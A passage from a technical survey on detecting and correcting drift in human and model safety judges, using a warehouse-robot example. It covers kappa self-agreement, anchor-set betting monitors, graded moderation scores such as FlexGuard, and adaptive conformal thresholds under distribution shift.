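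The first two operators have almost the same kappa, although the first has drifted and the second has only made slips. The direction of their changed verdicts distinguishes them. If the first operator's standard had not moved, the 20 changed verdicts should have split about evenly between the two directions. A split of 15 to 5 or more uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. Engineers should report the number of changes in each direction along with kappa.

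In the third row, one verdict is rare. The operator agrees with themselves on 94% of passes, but chance alone would give 94.2%, so kappa is slightly negative. *TRACE* (2026) reports this problem in a check of labels where 98.1% of verdicts fell into one category, and warns that kappa can approach zero even when raw agreement is above 90%. Some researchers therefore use Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that rare categories affect less. AC1 is 0.94 for the third row, which is also misleading because this operator never rejected the same pass twice.

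A safety judge's kappa can fall just because the robot has improved. As rejections become rare, chance agreement rises, and the same number of slips lowers kappa more. Kappas from different months are comparable only if the repeated cases contain a similar mix of good and bad runs.

### What repeats have shown

Several recent studies have measured self-agreement, though none of them used safety labels. Most asked people to label text.

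In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers marked 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate. In each of two batches, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers. One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats and the other to 67. Few labels changed to or from "annoying", and those changes showed no clear trend.

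The second annotator still found more of the phrases from 2026 papers annoying in the second batch (10.0%) than in the first (5.6%), with no trend within either batch. This kind of shift could not show up in the repeats, because both showings of each item fell in the same batch. Detecting drift over weeks requires showing the same items again weeks later.

Over longer gaps, consistency can differ widely between people. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), graders scored the same answers twice, about 10 weeks apart. The instructor had a weighted kappa (which counts near misses as partial agreement) of 0.82. For the least consistent undergraduate, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 0.68. Each judge therefore needs their own baseline, because a kappa of 0.6 would be a bad sign for the instructor but normal for that undergraduate.

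A person can also be more consistent on one part of a judgement than on another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven functions, such as "negotiation" or "return". Shvets did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Agreement between the three attempts (kappa) was 0.47 to 0.73 for where episodes began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. Shvets was the only reader and had also designed the scheme. If safety judges behave similarly, an operator might reliably notice when a robot came close to someone but differ from month to month on whether that was acceptable.

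When annotators change their labels, the new ones may be better. In Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues' *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), 25 people looked for social influence techniques in dialogues. They each labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again. They kept 65% of their original labels on average, and their time per text fell from 6.6 minutes to 5.9.

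A language model given 30 of the later examples matched the labels on the other texts slightly better than one given the earlier examples (0.536 versus 0.521 on a scale from 0 to 1). Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that the annotators had become more competent. However, the annotators had a question session after the first round, so the later labels and the test labels may both reflect clarifications that came too late for the first labels.

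Comparing judges with each other does not replace having each judge score the same items again. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes two annotators who scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either person's new scores correlated with their own earlier ones. This may be partly because the set included texts on which they had first disagreed strongly, which left plenty of room to converge. But two safety judges could also drift in the same direction, and their close agreement would then hide the change.

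### Timing and autopilot

Time stamps can reveal problems even without repeats. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, label 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Agreement between the three fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. It also depended on how far apart in time they had labelled the same tweet:

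| Time between first and last label | Tweets | $\kappa$ between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

(This kappa measures agreement between people, and it sets chance agreement at the level of someone picking labels at random.)

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time share a context and a similar level of energy, and have had no sessions in between that could shift their criteria. The table cannot establish this, because the time gaps grew along with fatigue and, as the researchers note, university deadlines. Labels on the same tweet were less than a day apart on average in the first two batches and more than 20 days apart in the last. Three students who label a tweet within the same minute might also be sitting together and talking, though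 the software did not show them each other's labels.

The researchers also looked for signs of autopilot, where an annotator repeats a label without much thought. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and two of the three annotators increasingly gave the same label five or more times in a row. Speed was a poor warning sign because annotators became much faster mostly before agreement dropped, and they spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

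Run length needs a baseline too. If labels come in random order and label $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of them, the average run is $1/(1-\sum p_i^2)$. In the finished Setswana data, 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average of 1.6. An average of 1.9 is higher, but a batch with more neutral tweets could also produce it. If an operator accepts 90% of a robot's passes, the average run would be 5.6 even with perfect attention. An engineer checking whether an operator is labelling on autopilot should compare the operator's runs with those in the same labels after shuffling.

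### Why the rejection rate is ambiguous

Suppose the warehouse operator used to reject 10% of runs and now rejects 20%. At first, each run included one pass by a person, the speeds were spread evenly from 0.60 to 1.00 m/s, and the operator's tolerance was 0.96 m/s. Three different changes could have doubled the rate:

| What changed | New situation | Runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | Tolerance falls to 0.92 m/s | 20% |
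| The policy | Every pass is 0.04 m/s faster | 20% |
| The cases | The floor is busier, with two passes per run | 19% |

The right response depends on what changed. If the robot has become faster, the engineer should correct the policy. If the floor is busier, the robot may need another route. If the operator's judgement has changed, the policy and the route may both be fine.

A steady rejection rate is ambiguous too. If the robot slows down while the operator becomes stricter by the same amount, the rate doesn't change. To separate these changes, the engineer needs cases that stay the same while the robot and the operator change.

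### The anchor-set method

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) developed a method for companies that use a model judge to monitor a language-model product. A drop in the judge's scores for the product's answers may mean that the product has become worse, or that the judge has changed, since the judge is also a commercial model and its provider may update it without notice. Li's method checks for changes in the judge separately.

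Before monitoring starts, the engineer sets aside a fixed collection of answers with human scores, called the anchor set. Li used 200.

After every fifth new item, the program picks one anchor at random and gives it to the current judge to rescore.

**Measuring the gap.** Let $y$ be the judge's score for the anchor and $h$ the human score, both between 0 and 1. The gap statistic is

$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}.$$

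The gap equals 0.5 when the judge and the human agree, and it is lower when the judge is harsher. The judge need not agree with the human scores, because the program records the judge's average gap at the start, $g_0$, and looks for departures from it. A worse product cannot affect the gap, because the anchors are old answers that never change.

**Accumulating evidence by betting.** The program starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the judge has become harsher. After each anchor, it multiplies its money by

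$$1 + \lambda\,(g_0 - g),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. A second bet, with the sign reversed, wins if the judge has become more lenient. The program chooses $\lambda$ from earlier anchors only. If the judge has not changed, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so no betting scheme can expect to gain.

By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money *ever* reaches $M$ times its starting value through luck alone is at most $1/M$. Li scored answers on five qualities and made two bets on each. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm across these ten bets to at most 10%, each bet has to grow a hundredfold before the alarm sounds. The engineer can check after every anchor without weakening this guarantee, however long the monitoring lasts.

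Suppose $g_0$ is 0.50 and an update lowers all the judge's scores by 0.2, which moves the gap to 0.40. With $\lambda = 1$, each anchor multiplies the money by 1.1, so the money takes 49 anchors to grow a hundredfold. At one anchor for every five items, the alarm sounds after 245 items. Real scores vary from one anchor to the next, so the money rises less smoothly.

**Deciding who changed.** A second monitor uses similar bets to look for a drop in the product's own scores. The program combines the two alarms, with a waiting period of $W$ items called the guard window:

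- *None*, if neither alarm has sounded.
- *Judge*, if the anchor alarm sounds before the product alarm or no more than $W$ items after it.
- *System*, if the product alarm sounds and the anchor alarm does not follow within $W$ items.

When both alarms sound within the window, the answer is "judge", because scores from a changed judge are no longer good evidence about the product. The product may also have become worse, so the engineer has to recheck it once the judge's scores are reliable again.

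In the warehouse, "system" would cover both the robot and its surroundings. An engineer could tell which of the two had changed by running an older version of the robot's policy on the current floor.

### How well it worked

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 answers from HelpSteer2, a public dataset, with the change occurring after the first 300. In one test, the provider's newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge. The new judge was slightly more lenient, raising the average score on any quality by at most 0.072. The method detected the change in all 60 streams, after a median of 498 items. With 50 anchors and one repeat for every 20 items, it detected the change in only 7% of streams.

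It never attributed the change to the product in that test, but this result was easy to achieve because the product monitor detects only falling scores, and a more lenient judge raises them.

A stricter judge is a harder test because it can set off the product alarm. Li told the same model to score more severely and ran 120 streams, half of which also contained a real decline in the product. The method correctly returned "judge" in 110 streams with a guard window of 300 items, and in 91 with a window of 50. The ten errors with the 300-item window came from streams where the product alarm sounded more than 300 items before the anchor alarm. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the stricter prompt lowered scores further, and the method was correct in all 120 streams. The version change was harder to detect on that dataset, where the method detected it in 50 of 60 streams.

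Li also gave the same anchor scores to two classical methods, a z-test and Page–Hinkley. The z-test compares the recent average gap with the starting one and raises an alarm if a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Li describes repeating this test after every observation as standard industry practice. Page–Hinkley adds up departures from the baseline and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, which Li set using 60 streams in which nothing changed.

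| Method (HelpSteer2) | False alarms, judge unchanged | New version detected | Stricter prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Repeated z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% |

(This comparison gives 97% for the version change, slightly below the 60 of 60 in the main test.)

The z-test fails because it is run so many times. Each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, but the risk of at least one false alarm in 27 independent tests is 75%. In 16 of the 60 streams, it raised an alarm before the judge had changed. Page–Hinkley kept false alarms low, but it detected the version change no more often than it raised an alarm when nothing had changed. The version change was small, and Page–Hinkley caught every case of a larger artificial change, so its 8% detection rate doesn't rule it out for judges whose standard moves a lot.

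The anchors can miss a change that affects only some cases. Li pools all topics, so a judge who became stricter only about computer code would barely move the average. The anchors could also miss an operator becoming stricter about just one narrow aisle. The method also assumes that the human scores remain a valid reference, and Li leaves open how often to renew them.

### When the judge is a person

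Li tested only model judges. Unlike people, a model that scores an anchor through a fresh request does not remember scoring it before, does not tire, and behaves the same whether or not it is being tested (at least in this setting).

If operators remember their earlier verdicts on the anchors and repeat them, the anchors will show no drift even if their judgement has changed. It helps to wait longer before repeating an anchor and to change how it looks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators compared pairs of answers and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. A warehouse recording could be mirrored or shown from another camera, provided the new view does not change how fast the robot seems to move.

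Rotating the anchors makes operators less likely to remember their earlier verdicts. If an operator judges 10 anchors a day and works through a pool of 100 in turn, each recording returns after 10 working days. A gap of five weeks, the shortest in Shvets' study, would require a pool of 250. The engineer can also replace a few recordings at a time, as long as enough old ones remain to link the new verdicts to the earlier standard.

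A matched anchor shows the operator a different pass with the same speed, distance and type of aisle, rather than an exact repeat. Matches sometimes occur in ordinary work. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a lone annotator of medieval Latin documents, where the same formulas recur weeks or months apart. Agreement on the repeated passages was above 99%, but the study treats this as an upper limit because standard phrases are easy to label consistently. Easy warehouse passes would be similarly uninformative, so most anchors should be close to the operator's limit.

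Matching new recordings to old ones weakens Li's guarantee against false alarms, which depends on drawing from the same cases that set the baseline. If the new recordings look slightly more dangerous than the old ones, an unchanged operator will reject more of them, and the bets will slowly build up false evidence that the operator has changed. An unchanged operator also gives different verdicts on different days, so estimating the starting gap well takes several rounds of judging.

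As with clean labels, the human scores should come from the operator, and the simplest choice is their verdicts from the first weeks. An alarm then means that the operator has moved away from their earlier standard, and whether the robot should adopt the new one is a separate decision.

Tiredness can set off the same alarm. To distinguish it from a change in tolerance, the anchor set could include some obvious violations and some obviously safe passes. An operator who has become stricter will reject more borderline passes but still judge the obvious ones correctly, while one who has stopped paying attention will start to get the obvious ones wrong. Spreading anchors over the whole shift also prevents an hour when the operator is tired from counting too heavily.

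People may take more care when they notice a test. The operator's verdicts on the anchor recordings would then reflect this careful standard while the ordinary verdicts drifted. Old recordings could be easy to spot once the robot has slowed down, because fast passes no longer occur in normal work. Showing live runs as recordings too, in the same viewer as the anchors, would make the difference less obvious.

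The anchors might change the standard they are supposed to measure. If 2 in 100 live passes are too fast, and the engineer adds 20 anchors of which half are too fast, the operator sees 12 violations in 120 passes, or 10% instead of 2%. In the dot experiments, people widened a category as its members became rare, so a steady supply of violations might slow that kind of drift. Nobody appears to have tested this with safety judges.

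Having the operator judge old recordings of fast passes again can show that the operator has become more lenient, even when the robot no longer drives fast. Unlike live runs, this doesn't require anyone to walk beside a fast robot.

### How much extra labelling the warehouse would need

At Li's rate of one anchor for every five ordinary judgements, the warehouse operator would give 200 extra verdicts over the 1,000-judgement period. At 30 seconds each, they would take an hour and 40 minutes. Judging a pool of 100 recordings twice at the start, to set the baseline, would take another hour and 40 minutes.

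A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose the anchors have speeds spread evenly from 0.75 to 1.25 m/s, so that the operator accepts half of them at first. Suppose also that an operator whose tolerance has not moved would still change 20% of their verdicts on a second viewing, half from accept to reject and half from reject to accept. Zamaraeva and colleagues' annotators changed 24% and 16% of theirs.

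When the tolerance drops from 1.0 to 0.9 m/s, a fifth of the recordings lie between the old and new limits. About 24% of anchor verdicts change from accept to reject, and 8% change from reject to accept. With one criterion and two bets, the money has to grow twentyfold to keep the risk of a false alarm below 10%. If $\lambda = 1$, each change to reject multiplies the money by 1.5 and each change to accept multiplies it by 0.5, so this growth takes about 72 anchors, or 360 ordinary judgements.

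In the example, however, the tolerance falls gradually, and the first anchors contain little evidence. If the program always chose the best possible bet, a typical alarm would come at these points:

| Ordinary judgements per anchor | Extra verdicts per 1,000 | Judgements before the alarm | Tolerance by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | about 510 | 0.85 m/s |
| 10 | 100 | about 660 | 0.80 m/s |
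| 20 | 50 | about 870 | 0.74 m/s |

A real program would be slower, because it has to learn how much to bet as it goes. Even at the highest rate, half of the drop in the operator's tolerance would happen before the alarm. Placing more of the anchors just below 1.0 m/s would trigger the alarm sooner, since those verdicts change first, but would make the set less useful for detecting a shift towards leniency.

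## Moving the threshold to match a new standard

Once an engineer knows that the warehouse operator has become stricter, the easiest repair is recalibration, which keeps the risk score and moves its cut-off. If the score rises with speed, every speed limit corresponds to some cut-off, so the engineer has only one number to find. Suppose the new tolerance is between 0.7 and 1.0 m/s. The operator judges a recording at 0.85 m/s, and each later recording is at the midpoint of the range still in doubt. After four judgements, the engineer knows the limit to within 0.02 m/s. The solver can then retrain the policy on the same score with the new cut-off.

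An operator who sometimes makes mistakes would have to judge more recordings, but still far fewer than it would take for new labels to outnumber old ones. Moving the threshold works only if the score ranks passes correctly at the new limit as well as the old one.

### Why a yes-or-no score adapts poorly

Accept/reject labels contain little information about cases far from the limit. The operator who judges speed by eye, with a tolerance of 1.0 m/s and errors of about 0.1 m/s, accepts 99.4% of passes at 0.75 m/s and 99.9% at 0.70 m/s. An estimator like the one in TraCeS learns these acceptance rates, so it can separate the two speeds only by detecting a difference of about one rejection in 200 passes. If the operator made no errors, both rates would be 100%, and the labels would provide no basis for scoring the speeds differently.

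*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in moderation models, which label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Platforms differ in what they allow, and their rules change over time. The paper's test, FlexBench, has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 answers, each assigned to one of five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. A language model proposed the tiers, people checked each one twice, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. The test has three levels of strictness. The strict level counts only benign cases as safe, the moderate level also allows the low tier, and the loose level allows the moderate tier too.

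Many moderation models can give a probability that a case is unsafe. For each level, Ding and colleagues chose the probability threshold that worked best on separate validation cases. They then measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of unsafe cases a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. On prompts, the Qwen3Guard model's F1 still fell from 83.0 at the strict level to 67.1 at the loose level, a drop of 19.2%. On answers, its F1 differed by 14.8% between its best and worst levels.

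Part of the drop on prompts comes from how F1 is calculated. Half the cases are unsafe at the strict level but only a quarter at the loose level, and F1 tends to fall when unsafe cases are rarer, because false alarms make up more of the warnings. A model that caught 80% of unsafe cases and flagged 20% of safe ones at both levels would score 80 at the strict level and 67 at the loose level. Comparing the model with another on the same cases is a fairer test.

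### Training a graded score

Ding and colleagues trained FlexGuard, a model that gives each case a category of harm and a risk score from 0 to 100. The public training data had only safe/unsafe labels, so the researchers used a model judge to score each case against a written standard that divides the scale into five 20-point tiers.

The model judge's scores sometimes conflicted with the original labels. To limit the effect of these conflicts, the researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 40 for cases labelled safe and between 40 and 100 for cases labelled unsafe. For example, a score of 70 becomes 28 if the original label is safe and 82 if it is unsafe. This raised agreement with human annotators slightly, from 69.9% to 72.1% on prompts and from 63.2% to 65.1% on answers.

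The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter language model, first to imitate the model judge's reasoning and scores. Next they used reinforcement learning, giving the model a reward of +1 or −1 for the category and between +2 and −2 for the score, depending on how close the score was to the target. If the target is 70, a prediction of 60 gets about 1.4 and a prediction of 0 gets −2.

An engineer can apply a strictness level by setting the threshold at the edge of a band, which is 20 for strict, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. Alternatively, they can collect some safe/unsafe labels under the new standard, try every threshold and keep the one with the best F1. The table compares both methods with other models. GPT-5 and Doubao-1.8 received written instructions for each level instead of a threshold.

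| Model | Prompts: strict | Moderate | Loose | Answers: strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 | 73.5 | 81.2 | 73.7 |
| FlexGuard, band edges | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 75.8 | 83.2 | 77.0 |
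| FlexGuard, tuned threshold | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |

With tuned thresholds, FlexGuard's F1 on prompts fell by only 7% between its best and worst levels. Using the band edges as thresholds worked nearly as well in most columns and needs no new labels. WildGuard's scores of 66.7 and 54.5 on answers are what a model would get by calling every answer unsafe, so its best threshold apparently flagged everything.

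Most of FlexGuard's advantage came from what its scores measured. Ding and colleagues trained several versions of the same model and reported these results on answers:

| Training | Average F1 | Worst level |
|---|---|---|
| Safe/unsafe labels | 64.6 | 56.2 |
| Random scores, low for safe cases and high for unsafe ones | 58.5 | 46.7 |
| Scores from the model judge | 75.3 | 72.8 |
| The same scores, adjusted to fit the labels | 77.7 | 74.1 |
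| Adjusted scores and reinforcement learning | 80.3 | 75.8 |

The second row shows that a scale from 0 to 100 does not help if the scores contain no more information about severity than the labels. In the warehouse, the engineer could ask the operator to grade passes from comfortable to dangerous instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

FlexBench is a favourable test for this approach. Its three levels are thresholds on a single severity ranking, so changing the level cannot reverse the order of two cases. A real judge who becomes stricter might also change their mind about which of two cases is worse. The levels were fixed in advance, and no judge in the study changed over time.

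### A threshold that limits missed violations

Tuning for F1 gives a good balance of precision and recall on the validation cases, but it does not show what share of future violations a system will miss. Conformal prediction can limit that share, under one main condition. Feldman and colleagues used it to build their quadcopter warning system.

A person watches simulated flights and stops any that become unsafe. The program stores the state in which each stopped flight ended, including the position and speed. It will warn when a later flight comes close to one of these flagged states, so it needs to decide how close is too close:

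1. For each flagged state, measure the distance to the nearest other flagged state.
2. Sort these distances from smallest to largest.
3. Take the $k$-th smallest as the warning distance.

With $N$ flagged states and an allowed miss rate of $\varepsilon$, the rule for $k$ is

$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 25 flagged states and a miss rate of at most 10%, $26\times0.9=23.4$, so $k$ is 24.

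The reasoning depends only on ranks. Suppose a 26th unsafe state arises in the same way as the first 25. It is no more likely than any of the others to be the most isolated, so its distance is equally likely to take any of the 26 ranks. The chance that it is among the 24 smallest is 24/26, or 92.3%. With $k=23$, the chance would be 88.5%, which is too low. (The new state may itself be the nearest neighbour of an old one, but Feldman and colleagues prove that ignoring this only makes the warning more cautious.)

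The result holds for any measure of distance, though a poor measure causes more false alarms. Feldman and colleagues reduced false alarms by subtracting the distance to the nearest safe state. The number of flags limits how low a miss rate the method can guarantee. With 25 flags, the limit is 1/26, or 3.8%. The guarantee is an average over all the sets of 25 flags the person might have produced, so a particular set can give a higher miss rate.

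In one experiment, an annotator watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss it. The researchers repeatedly built the warning system from 30 of the unsafe flights and 100 of the safe ones, then tested it on the rest. The average miss rate stayed below the allowed rate at every setting. In another experiment, one of the researchers flagged 52 of 100 simulated flights around furniture as unsafe. The team set the allowed miss rate, $\varepsilon$, to 0.096, because missing 9.6% of the 52% that were unsafe would leave about 5% of all flights unsafe without warning. In 30 real flights with a policy that reacted to the warnings, the quadcopter stayed higher above a table and no longer flew through a ladder.

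### When past and future flags differ

The argument about ranks requires past and future flags to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. A change in the policy can break this condition even if the judge stays the same. In simulation, the original quadcopter policy collided in 52% of flights. When the quadcopter was forbidden to enter the region near flagged states, it still collided in 32%, mostly at obstacle corners outside that region. Collisions fell to 14% when it kept its original policy until a warning and then steered towards an earlier safe flight.

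If the judge becomes stricter, the condition also fails, and so does the assumption that the set of unsafe states is fixed. In the warehouse, speed can serve as the score. Suppose passes are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s and the operator has rejected 25 of them under a tolerance of 1.0 m/s. With $k=24$, the program warns at or above the speed of the second-slowest rejected pass, which is 1.04 m/s on average, and misses 7.7% of the passes that the operator would reject. If the tolerance falls to 0.7 m/s, the program also misses every pass between 0.7 and 1.0 m/s, which raises the share it misses to 42%. The engineer asked for at most 10%.

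Feldman and colleagues apply an existing theorem that limits the damage:

$$\text{miss rate}\le \varepsilon+\frac{N}{N+1}\,(2D-D^2).$$

Here $D$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any event. Under the new standard, 37.5% of rejected passes fall in a range where the operator used to reject none, so $D$ is 0.375 and the ceiling is 69%. The theorem is correct, but this ceiling is too loose to be much use, and the engineer has to know $D$ to calculate it.

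If the operator instead becomes more lenient and tolerates passes at up to 1.2 m/s, the program warns about every pass they would reject. The miss guarantee still holds, but the program also warns needlessly about passes between 1.04 and 1.2 m/s.

Feldman and colleagues suggest comparing two judges who may disagree by building a warning region from each person's flags and checking how many of the other's flags fall inside it. The same check could compare one operator's flags from March and June. If too many of the June flags fall outside the March region, the engineer can start again with 25 recent rejections. Under the 0.7 m/s tolerance, these rejections would put the warning at about 0.76 m/s.

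### Adjusting the threshold after every verdict

Instead of waiting for a new set of flags, the program can adjust its threshold each time it learns whether it was right. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed the rule

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ is the miss rate that the program currently uses to set its threshold, and $\eta$ is the step size. The error $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise.

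Suppose for now that the warning is only a light on the robot and does not change its speed, so the operator judges every pass as driven. Each rejected pass is then either a catch or a miss. With a target of 0.1, a current setting of 0.1 and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, a miss gives

$$0.1+0.005\,(0.1-1)=0.0955.$$

The program becomes more cautious. A catch raises the setting to 0.1005, so nine catches cancel one miss.

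Gibbs and Candès proved that the average miss rate approaches the target however the data change:

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\eta}{T\eta}.$$

With the numbers above, the gap after 10,000 rejected passes is at most 1.8 percentage points. After 1,000 it could be up to 18 points, so the theorem allows a miss rate as high as 28%. The theorem gives no guarantee for any particular pass or week. For example, a system that missed no violations for nine months and then missed all of them in the tenth would average a miss rate of 10% if violations were equally common throughout.

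The theorem can also hold when the warnings aren't useful. Suppose the tolerance drops to 0.7 m/s but the program keeps its old rejections, all between 1.0 and 1.5 m/s. It has no stored rejections between 0.7 and 1.0 m/s, so no setting puts the threshold there. After about 65 more rejected passes, 27 of them missed, $\alpha_t$ falls below zero and the program warns about every pass. With no misses, $\alpha_t$ rises above zero, the threshold returns to 1.0 m/s and the misses resume. To average 10% misses, the program has to warn about every pass nearly three-quarters of the time.

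Gibbs and Candès recommend regularly recomputing the scores and their distribution from recent data. Here, that would add rejections below 1.0 m/s and allow a sensible threshold. A larger step would make the setting change faster. With a step of 0.02, the setting would reach zero after about 16 rejected passes, with 7 misses, but it would also vary more when the operator's standard was steady.

The researchers tested the method on share-price volatility and on county vote totals from the 2020 US election, which they ordered by time zone. When the data shifted, coverage fell well short of 90% with a fixed setting but stayed close to 90% with the adaptive one. In both tests, the correct answer came from a measurement or a count, not from a person whose standard could change.

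### Verdicts on blocked cases

The update requires a verdict on every case, including those the system would have blocked. If a warning makes the robot slow down, the operator never sees the original fast pass and cannot say whether they would have rejected it. The operator can still judge misses, because the robot drives those passes at full speed. A program that used only the verdicts it received would count misses but no catches, and $\alpha_t$ would fall until the program warned about everything. If it instead counted every warning as a correct catch, needless warnings would loosen the threshold.

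One solution is to ask about a random sample of the blocked cases. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) divides each step by the probability of receiving a verdict, so that a few verdicts can make up for the missing ones. The warehouse operator could judge simulated replays of one warning in ten, showing the pass at its intended speed. A confirmed catch would then raise the setting by 0.005 instead of 0.0005. A miss would still lower it by 0.0045, because the operator always sees misses.

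Zhao and colleagues also adjust the threshold directly instead of choosing it from stored scores, which avoids the alternation in the warehouse example. With a step of 0.05 m/s, each miss lowers the speed threshold by 0.045 m/s and each catch raises it by 0.005 m/s. After the tolerance drops to 0.7 m/s, the threshold falls from 1.04 to about 0.8 m/s within about 40 rejected passes, of which the program misses about nine. It then settles near 0.78 m/s, where the program misses one in ten rejected passes.

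In one of their experiments, a human expert taught a robot arm to wipe away a drawn line with straight strokes, then switched to a zigzag. The robot's measured uncertainty rose, and it requested help more often and learned the new motion faster than a robot using an earlier method. However, the expert showed the robot what to do instead of accepting or rejecting what it did, and the switch was sudden.

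Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, consider a system that, on each case, either requests the correct answer or decides alone and gets no feedback on its decision. They prove that if the system requests answers for a random share $T^{-1/3}$ of $T$ cases, or about 100 in 1,000, the expected share of correct decisions falls below the target by at most the order of $T^{-1/3}$. The proof assumes that the correct answers do not depend on what the system does, which would be false for an operator who judges each pass by comparing it with recent ones.

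Sometimes the right answer is revealed only when the system's output includes it. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) gives the example of a document search, in which a user can point out the right document only if the search returned it. The paper's method assumes that the cases come from a fixed distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) drops that assumption.

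### Risk control under drift

Conformal risk control extends the same idea from misses to other kinds of loss, such as the share of runs that a system accepts and that turn out to be failures. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply it to AI agents that look up documents and use software tools. They combine the risk scores of an agent's steps by multiplication, much as TraCeS does, and accept a run if the total is at or below a threshold $\lambda$. From $n$ checked runs, they choose the largest threshold that satisfies

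$$\frac{1+\text{number of failed runs accepted at }\lambda}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

For 100 checked runs and a target of 8%, the threshold can let through at most seven failures.

This guarantee also requires past and future runs to be exchangeable. Opoku and Banahene add an allowance for drift, assuming that similar runs have similar risk. In one test, the median allowance was 67.5 percentage points, although accepted failures made up only 0.3% of runs. They advise engineers to treat a large allowance as a sign that the old runs no longer apply, and to respond by accepting fewer runs, collecting new ones to check, or sending cases to a person.

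*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) covers a shift between old and new data if the engineer supplies weights describing how the two differ. For a judge whose standard drifts, those weights would have to describe how the judge had changed, which the engineer is trying to find out.

Online updates avoid that requirement by reacting to errors as they occur. In *PromptShift-CRC*, the same researchers tested whether it also helps to give more weight to past cases that resemble the current one. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, simulated five kinds of data stream, each with three abrupt shifts, and aimed for violations in 10% of cases:

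| Threshold | Violations overall | First 150 cases after a shift | Worst 120 cases in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the start | 66.6% | 80.2% | 98.6% |
| Recomputed from recent cases | 14.6% | 31.1% | 52.4% |
| Recent cases and the online update | 9.9% | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| Several step sizes combined (DtACI) | 9.1% | 7.9% | 15.8% |

The online update accounted for most of the difference. Weighting similar cases changed the violation rate after a shift by at most about half a percentage point compared with equally strict thresholds. Even the best method had a stretch of 120 cases with a violation rate well above the target, though some such stretches would occur by chance.

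The results on real model outputs were less dramatic. After the toxicity of prompts to the language model GPT-2 shifted up or down, a fixed threshold had violations in 14.4% of cases, compared with about 10% or slightly less for the online methods. Meeting a risk target can also leave a system useless. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, every method came close to the target but called for intervention on at least 99.9% of questions, so the language model was almost never allowed to answer.

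In these tests, a fixed answer key or classifier supplied the verdicts, and only the cases changed. An online update cannot distinguish a change in the cases from a change in the judge. It also loosens the threshold when errors are rare. Suppose the warehouse program counts every pass that the operator doesn't reject as a success. If the operator stops watching, every pass counts as a success, and with a step of 0.02 the program would go from its starting setting of 0.1 to its loosest setting in 450 passes.

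Averages can also hide bad outcomes in a single system. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that a method that controls a policy's expected risk can still fail in a particular deployment if the risk varies widely.

### When the operator objects to something new

Moving a threshold can account for a change in how much risk a judge tolerates, but not for a change in what the judge considers risky. When participants in Shankar and colleagues' study relaxed a criterion from "all" to "most", the program could have applied a new cut-off to the same count. A newly added criterion, however, requires the program to measure something else.

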